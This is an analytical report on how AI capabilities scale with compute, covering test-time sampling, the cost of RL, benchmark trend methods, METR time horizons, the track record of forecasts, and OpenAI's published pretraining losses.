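Developers can also spend more compute each time someone uses a model. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed that the model's accuracy rose smoothly with the logarithm of both RL compute and thinking time. Letting a model reason for longer usually helps, with the exceptions described in the previous section. The alternative is to have it try the same problem many times.

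Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
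| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Making ten times as many attempts at a problem has roughly the same effect as making each attempt ten times as likely to succeed. If a benchmark's problems range evenly from easy to very hard on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve about the same number of additional problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) often found this pattern as attempts increased over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. If every bug had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed, ten attempts would have fixed 82% of them. The slower rise means the model had close to zero chance of fixing many of the bugs on any one attempt.

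The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so someone still has to find the right one. Picking an attempt at random succeeds with probability p, however many there are. Taking a vote works only if the right answer is also the most common. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives o1's results on the AIME mathematics competition with several ways of choosing:

- 74% with a single attempt
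- 83% with a vote among 64 attempts
- 93% when a trained scoring model ranked 1,000 attempts

A version of o1 scored 213 points in a programming olympiad that allowed 50 submissions per problem, using tests and a scoring model to choose what to submit. Random choices would have averaged 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, with the official marking program checking its answers instead.

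An unreliable check puts a limit on what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones, and the developer uses the first answer it accepts. The chance that this answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)·f).

If 1% of a model's attempts are correct and pass the check, and another 1% are wrong but also pass, only half of the accepted answers are correct, and making more attempts does not improve that share. Accordingly, Brown and colleagues found that the gains from repeated attempts carried over directly to programming and formal proofs, where a computer can verify the answer, but a developer selling legal advice or market analysis has no program that can do this.

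Thinking time can partly replace model size. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) chose how to use thinking time based on each problem's difficulty, which was more than four times as efficient as sampling many answers and keeping the best. At equal compute, a small model with extra thinking could beat one 14 times its size, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. This condition matters because, in the repeated-attempt formula, no number of attempts will help if p is zero. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best method also depends on the scoring model, which may judge answers badly if it was trained on another model's output.

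If a model will make many attempts at each question, that is another reason to pretrain it on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) accounts for both the compute used by repeated attempts and their benefit, and concludes that training on much more text than the rule recommends makes the best use of compute.

Repeated attempts matter during RL as well, because a model learns nothing from a problem that it never solves. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of including a right answer, and 512 have a 99% chance. But making more attempts per problem leaves less compute for updating the model. In *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), Cheng, Xie and colleagues studied this trade-off in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments and found that the best number of attempts per problem grew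 with the budget and then leveled off. On their easier problems, 512 attempts still did best when they tried as many as 2,048, while on the harder set the best number leveled off sooner. Where it leveled off also depended on the base model and the problem set, so a developer can't simply copy the number from another project. Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts hardly mattered, but they tested only 8 to 32. Using a large model to judge the answers also takes compute, which *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts as part of the RL budget.

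### Ord's case that RL is expensive

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that developers would soon be unable to afford much more progress from RL. He compared the slopes of two OpenAI charts that plot o1's AIME score against RL compute and thinking compute. The compute axes have no numbers, but each seems to cover about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from only about 33% to 66%. At half the slope, RL compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking. A later chart for o3 roughly fits this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

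To bring in pretraining, Ord used estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, is worth a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Combining the two comparisons gives

100 × pretraining ≈ 1,000 × thinking ≈ 1,000,000 × RL.

The last number is very sensitive to the slopes. If RL needed 1.5 times as many powers of ten as thinking, rather than twice as many, the number would be about 32,000 instead of a million.

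Ord argued that RL had still been a good use of compute because it started from so little. The table shows how a tenfold increase in RL compute affects total training compute.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after 10 times the RL | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 times |
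| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 times |

Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as it seemed to for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord expected the other leading companies to have perhaps one more tenfold increase left that would add little to their total training compute.

Ord also argued that most of the benefit of RL comes from longer answers. In an early comparison, RL improved the model's answers somewhat at a fixed length, but letting it reason roughly 30 times longer improved them much more. A developer pays for training once but pays for thinking every time someone uses the model, so selling to more customers does not spread out the cost of thinking.

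### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but questions how well the evidence supports Ord's numbers. Those numbers are based on a few points from charts with unlabeled axes, and the slope depends on the training method. In a comparison by Khatri and colleagues, the slope for ScaleRL was more than twice that for GRPO, an older method. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

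The cost of longer thinking may fall quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach the same score, at about a third of the cost. If the price fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI cautions that smaller, cheaper models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

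A reader commenting on *How well does RL scale?* objected that RL raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. If so, a version of Grok 4 without RL would not match the finished model even with a hundred times the thinking time, and the exchange rate between RL and thinking would not hold on the hardest tasks. Ord replied that RL does make longer reasoning useful, but that customers then have to pay for it.

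Another commenter questioned Ord's explanation for the poor slope, that RL gets far less information from each unit of compute than pretraining does. A constant disadvantage would shift the curve along a logarithmic axis without flattening it. Ord agreed and suggested a better explanation. R1's answers grew steadily longer as DeepSeek trained it, so each update took more compute than the last. If the compute per update grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows as the square of that number, and a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many updates. This would halve the slope, though developers could avoid some of the loss by controlling the length of answers.

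Later evidence has weakened Ord's broader expectation that compute would drive less progress. Ord believed gains from pretraining had stalled, but the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since early 2026 than before. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that reasoning models' scores were rising two to three times as fast as other models' scores on three of its four measures. Those three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. Developers changed their RL, thinking time and methods together, so the speedup doesn't show what RL alone contributed or what it cost.

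### Untrained tasks and better base models

Most RL curves measure performance on problems like the ones in training. Khatri and colleagues found that scores on other tests generally rose with the pass rate on these problems, but with small batches, those scores stopped improving while the pass rate kept rising.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested transfer more widely. They trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. They also fitted curves to the first 200 updates of two Qwen runs, then continued the runs to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute. The curves' forecasts held for mathematics but were unreliable for programming and planning.

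A developer could not have told from the first 200 updates which of the two runs was approaching a ceiling, because an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the early results almost equally well. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming leveled off.

RL can also reduce the share of problems a model solves when it gets many attempts at each. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and RL raises this to 60% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 30%, but the share it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Cheng and colleagues often saw this pattern in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task, RL raised Qwen's score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from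 34% to 51% with 1,024. A developer who plans to use both RL and repeated attempts therefore can't just add the two forecast gains.

A better base model changes the RL curve as well. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study this cheaply. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL to teach a selection of them to solve chess puzzles. Their law for the score after RL is

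R = f(L) + g(N, T)·log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref),

where L is pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL is the RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term is the score at the reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. Models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after the same amount of RL (rank correlation −0.93 to −0.99), and those that had seen more text also improved faster. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

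Shen and colleagues used the law to estimate the best share of a compute budget to give to RL. That share grew with total compute, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These percentages may not apply to large language models, but the trend suggests that developers should not keep the RL share fixed as budgets grow.

The law has no ceiling because most of the RL runs were too short to reveal one. Only the 20-million-parameter model had runs long enough to fit an S-curve, and its fitted ceiling rose as pretraining loss fell. Scout's higher ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments is consistent with this. A ceiling fitted to today's base model is therefore likely to be too low for a better one, but these experiments are too small for a developer of leading models to estimate by how much.

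## Trends across released models

Most people who forecast AI progress can't run training experiments, so they relate the benchmark scores of released models to training compute or release date. This observational method costs little, and it covers the strongest models after post-training, a stage most controlled experiments leave out.

The main weakness of trends across released models is that the models can differ in almost everything at once, including data, network design and post-training, so a gap in their scores need not come from compute. Companies also release mostly the models that turned out well. If half of all runs at some budget scored 50% and half scored 60%, and companies published only the better half, a curve through the published scores would overestimate the expected score of a new run at that budget by 5 points.

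The compute figures are often guesses. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet starts from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that training cost "a few $10M's". For Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, so using those figures to study how scores depend on compute would be circular.

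### A few dimensions behind many benchmarks

*How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) fitted curves from training compute to benchmark scores and extrapolated them over a tenfold increase in compute. The forecasts missed the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, by about 6 points. They missed scores on individual tasks by about 18 points, an error that can be as large as the improvement a developer is paying for. Owen got the most accurate results from an S-shaped curve, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

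Such errors arise partly because some developers get much more ability from the same compute than others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) dealt with this by relating compute to a measure of general ability, and that measure to the score being predicted. They collected eight benchmark scores for each of 77 models from 21 families, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models. One combination, roughly an average of all eight scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three together accounted for about 97%. Models that are good at one of these tests therefore tend to be good at the others.

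Their law has two parts. For a model in family f trained with compute C,

S = θ_f·log C + ν_f, and score on a new task = σ(β·S + α),

where S is the short list of abilities and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constants θ_f and ν_f belong to one family, while β and α are the same for all models. On the main component, tenfold more compute was worth 0.52 units in Meta's Llama 2 family but only 0.13 in OPT, an earlier Meta family.

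Ruan and colleagues tested the second part on four tasks that Wei's team had listed as emergent. They fitted the curve to weaker models, most of which did poorly on the tasks, and used it to predict the scores of stronger ones. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error, in points out of 100.

| Task | Predicted from training compute | Predicted from the ability measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
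| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 25 | 11 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 35 | 10 |

Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results. The method worked too for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The team used weaker models to predict the AgentBench scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 to within about 1.5 points. Their forecast for GPT-4 on a second agent benchmark was about 6 points off. Programming ability was the most useful predictor on both benchmarks.

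These forecasts need the stronger model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so someone must already have trained it. They are good for estimating what else an existing model can do. A developer that has only a budget would first have to predict S from compute, and the fourfold difference between Llama 2 and OPT shows how much this prediction depends on the developer's own methods.

### The best score a budget can buy

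*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best score, rather than the typical score, that developers can attain with a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses about 7,000 evaluations of open models from 2022 to 2026, many of which are different post-trained versions of the same base models. For each of six benchmarks, it estimates the curve of score against compute that 98% of models fall below.

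The fitting method penalizes each model above the curve by 0.98 times its distance from the curve, and each model below by 0.02 times its distance. Raising the curve slightly reduces the total penalty by 0.98 times the increase for each model above and adds 0.02 times the increase for each model below. These changes cancel when 2% of the models are above the curve, which puts the curve at the intended 98% level. Using this level instead of the single best score keeps one unusual result from setting the boundary.

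| Benchmark | Attainable score with 10²⁴ FLOP | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Moved up somewhat |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 53.9% | Moved up |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Stable |

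Pretraining on that scale costs about $1.9 million in chip rental, as calculated earlier.

To see whether the boundaries lasted, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and counted how many models from the next period fell below. On the four stable benchmarks, the share stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. This test would not detect a boundary set too high, because even one that no model could reach would have 100% of models below it and miss the target by only 2 points. But a boundary set far too high would have done badly on the distance-based penalty, where the curves beat a flat line by about a fifth. The old boundaries also held in a later check on 2,400 other models, released up to March 2026, with exceptions mainly in mathematics, where models with a lot of compute set the new records.

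Post-training probably explains much of the difference between subjects. Models without post-training already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following, where better post-training had more room to help. Developers can therefore rely on an old boundary more for knowledge than for mathematics.

Model size is a less stable guide than compute. Between the start and end of the data, the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Developers have trained small models on more and more text, which can raise the attainable MMLU-Pro score for a given size without raising it for a given amount of compute.

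### Training for the test

Scores can also improve because developers prepare their models for the kind of test that researchers use. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from cheating, in which a developer trains on the actual test questions. Adding many other multiple-choice exam questions to the training data breaks no rule, but the model will score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that has rarely seen the format.

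On MMLU, newer models seemed to get more out of the same compute than older ones. To remove the effect of differences in preparation, researchers in one study gave every model the same additional training on exam-style questions before testing it. Old and new models then followed the same scaling law, and accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale. Apparent emergence also largely disappeared, even where the choice of metric could not explain it.

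This is strong evidence that part of the apparent progress on MMLU came from practice on exam-style questions. That practice may still be useful to a buyer who wants a model that handles such questions well. But anyone who took the raw MMLU trend to show that models were using compute better would have expected similar gains on tasks nobody had trained for.

Zhang and colleagues checked for leaked questions by testing whether models released after the 2025 AIME mathematics competition scored higher on it than their results on an older mathematics test would predict. These models did slightly better than predicted, but among 90 models the difference could have been chance (p = 0.15). The check would not detect general practice in competition mathematics, because that should raise scores on both tests.

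### One index from many benchmarks

A single benchmark can track progress for only a few years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It is based on item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI describes the basic formula as

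expected score = σ(a·(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A fitting program finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

An easy test might have b = 0 and a hard one b = 4, both with a = 1. Three models with abilities of 2, 4 and 6 would score 88%, 98% and 99.8% on the easy test, but 12%, 50% and 88% on the hard one, so the two best models are hardly separated except on the hard test. A model with a score on only one of the tests can still go on the same scale, as long as enough other models have scores on both.

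Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126, with an uncertainty range of 115 to 133, so small differences between early models mean little.

Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of the 17 models that had set a new record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 8, 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterward, nearly twice as fast. The 90% range is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change. Two lines fitted better than one in about 90% of resampled datasets by the more lenient of two standard criteria, and in about 80% by the stricter one.

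That is fairly good evidence of a speedup, but weaker evidence of a sudden one. Epoch AI compared the two lines with a single straight line, not with a smoothly accelerating curve. When it later compared eight kinds of curve, several accelerating ones predicted held-out scores about as well as a break between reasoning models and others. Each would give a different forecast for the years ahead.

### Task length as a measure of ability

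ECI points have no meaning outside the index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures ability in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, which is usually much less.

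METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate. If t is the human time, h is the horizon and k is the steepness, the curve is

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k).

The chance of success is one half when t = h. With a horizon of two hours and a steepness of 1, the model would have an 80% chance on tasks of 30 minutes, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 73 seconds, so a long horizon doesn't mean that a model is reliable on long tasks. The 50% is also an average over tasks of very different difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

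The speed of the trend depends on the years and tasks included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports how the doubling time changed when METR enlarged its task collection from 170 to 228.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

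(The first row uses the original results for models from before 2023 in both columns.) The new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made progress across the same models look faster. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human completion times. METR estimated the others, and in May 2026 it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

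It has since added harder tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, horizons would grow about 3.3-fold in a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

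METR's estimate of the doubling time is more trustworthy than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results allowing for errors in the human completion times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time is double what it should be, every horizon doubles too, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. An error that grows with task length, however, could make the trend itself wrong. This could happen if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

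Equal proportional increases in horizon may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI models than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On the enlarged task collection, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of an hour. Part of the rapid growth between those two models probably came from crossing this easier range, but the growth since then can't have, because horizons were already past it.

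The tasks also favor models because most are self-contained and have a program to check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two exceptions in the November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On work that has no clear check, a model will probably do worse than its horizon suggests.

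### One speedup per laboratory

A frontier trend follows whichever company is ahead, so it can hide each company's own trend. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the 2024 speedup in ECI reflected a speedup at OpenAI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of improvement each roughly doubled once, OpenAI's around the time it introduced reasoning models and Anthropic's in late 2025.

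Suppose company A improves by 8 points a year for two years and by 16 points a year after that, while company B improves by 10 points a year for four years and by 20 points a year after that.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Best score | Yearly gain in the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| 2 | 116 | 120 | 120 | 10 |
| 4 | 148 | 140 | 148 | 14 |
| 6 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 16 |
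| 8 | 212 | 220 | 220 | 20 |

Growth in the best score speeds up, then speeds up again when B takes the lead, but its final pace is only twice the original. A forecaster would be wrong to read the two accelerations as two doublings of the pace and to expect a third.

If Anthropic's speedup came from the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects, it is a one-time gain that OpenAI had already made. If it came from AI doing some of the research, it could compound. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research is probably the main reason.

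Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The timing fits nostalgebraist's account, but a delayed copy of OpenAI's change would look much the same on a chart as a new effect from AI researchers. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that METR's published figures also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On that reading, part of the gain came from a bigger model.

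### Why a trend over time is not a return on investment

A chart of scores against dates can't separate the effect of higher spending from that of better methods. Suppose that ability rises by b points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor e, then

points gained per year = b·(log₁₀ g + log₁₀ e).

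If b = 14 and compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold each year, ability rises by 15 points a year. An investor who credited the whole rise to compute would conclude that a tenfold increase in compute adds 15/log₁₀ 4, or 25 points, when it actually adds 14. If compute grew twofold and efficiency sixfold, ability would rise at the same rate, but the investor's estimate would be 50 points.

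Comparing models that used similar amounts of compute shows how large the effects of other factors can be. The figures below are from Epoch AI, with time horizons measured on METR's original tasks.

| Open model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2 minutes | 125 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 27 minutes | 139 |
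| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 42 minutes | 140 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 54 minutes | 145 |

In 17 months the horizon grew about 24-fold, while training compute grew by 40%. The extra training compute explains almost none of the increase in horizon. Better training methods don't explain all of it either, because the later models also use more compute for reasoning each time they run. Conversely, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute to train as GPT-5, which came out a month later and had a slightly longer horizon.

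Companies find better methods partly by running experiments, which use compute that isn't included in these figures. The return on a whole research budget may therefore be higher or lower than the return on one larger training run, and a trend across released models doesn't measure either return.

### How the forecasts fared

People have nonetheless used such trends to make forecasts, some of which can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd writes that what they expected in six months generally took six to 18.

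In March 2025 Todd argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, thinking time and software for agents would all keep delivering gains, which they did. But the numbers Todd extrapolated from the trend were too low. For example, Todd projected a score of 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September of that year. Benchmark scores can exaggerate such a miss because they climb fastest in the middle of the range, so a forecast that places progress a year too late may be off by 60 points. Still, one would expect a straight line fitted before a speedup to give forecasts that are too low.

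Forecasts that assume progress will speed up can overshoot. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, assumed that AI would increasingly accelerate its own development. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%.

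Judgments of a forecast's accuracy can change within months. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 66, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours on harder tasks, which is close to the original forecast.

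All of these forecasts cover the same year and a half, in which progress sped up, so nearly everyone who expected the old pace underestimated it. Because these errors share a cause, the scores are closer to one test of extrapolation than to dozens. They are good evidence that recent forecasters were too cautious, but a poor basis for adding a fixed correction to the next forecast.

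## Loss records published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders who compare released models usually don't know their final pretraining loss, because companies have treated it as a trade secret. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published these losses for models going back more than three years. Neither company gave the compute used for each model, so the records show how loss changed over time but not how it scales with compute. They are still the best evidence so far on how closely loss and ability have moved together in the leading models.

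### The loss of OpenAI's models

Pachocki released OpenAI's figures on November 22. They describe base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain, who analyzed the record at METR, counted 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase.

The first two values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

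| Model | Released | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Internal model | Not released as of November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, which is equivalent to building a predictor. If two computers run the same model, one can send the other a text by transmitting only what the model fails to predict. This takes loss/ln 2 bits per token on average. At GPT-4's loss, a million tokens of this code would compress to about 164 kilobytes, and at GPT-6.2 Astra's to about 137 kilobytes, not counting the model itself.

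Most of the improvement came at the start and end of the record. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4. GPT-4.5, a larger model, did better, but OpenAI's main line of models caught up with it only in 2026, after loss had begun to fall again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's base models therefore hardly got better at predicting code for most of the period in which ChatGPT became much more capable.

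### Which abilities appeared at which loss

Pachocki wants AI companies to use loss to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. As 机器之心 summarizes the argument, loss condenses a wide range of abilities into one number and doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do. A company can also measure it before the reinforcement learning stage, and a falling loss may be a sign of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Under the resulting proposal, as Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behavior well enough.

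OpenAI's main example of an ability tied to loss is mathematics. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematical results, and expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68.

The link to mathematics was visible only after the fact. Yudkowsky objected that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. His objection also applies to the new forecast, which gives a range of losses without naming an ability. A real test would need a list, written in advance, of problems that a model with a loss of 0.70 will solve and a model with a loss of 0.76 will not.

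OpenAI has found that as loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning first, 机器之心 reports. This would be expected if loss reflects how much a model can work out in predicting a single token. But the finding applies to a whole class of tasks and doesn't show which task a model will be able to do next.

### Seven times faster since February 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

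Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. Suppose that avoidable loss follows L − E = K·C^(−b), where E is the floor, K and b are constants and C is effective compute (compute times the efficiency of the methods). If C grows by a factor g each year, then

yearly fall in loss ≈ b·ln g·(L − E).

When C grows at a steady rate, the loss L falls by less each year as it approaches its floor E. L − E is the same just before and just after the break, so if b is unchanged, a slope 7.1 times as steep requires ln g to be 7.1 times as large. The new growth factor g must therefore equal the old one raised to the power of 7.1.

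| Yearly growth in effective compute before the break | Growth needed for a slope 4 times as steep | 7.1 times as steep | 10 times as steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 times | 18 times | 58 times |
| 2 times | 16 times | 137 times | 1,024 times |
| 3 times | 81 times | about 2,400 times | about 59,000 times |

Only the top row looks achievable. The standard formula can therefore explain the break if the effective compute in OpenAI's base models grew very slowly before 2026. Otherwise, something the formula holds constant must have changed, such as the training data or the exponent.

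There is independent evidence that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong comments, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw argues that OpenAI applied this backlog of ordinary human research, then used compute that had become available in the meantime for a quick series of larger runs. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for a large run of three to four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the leading explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

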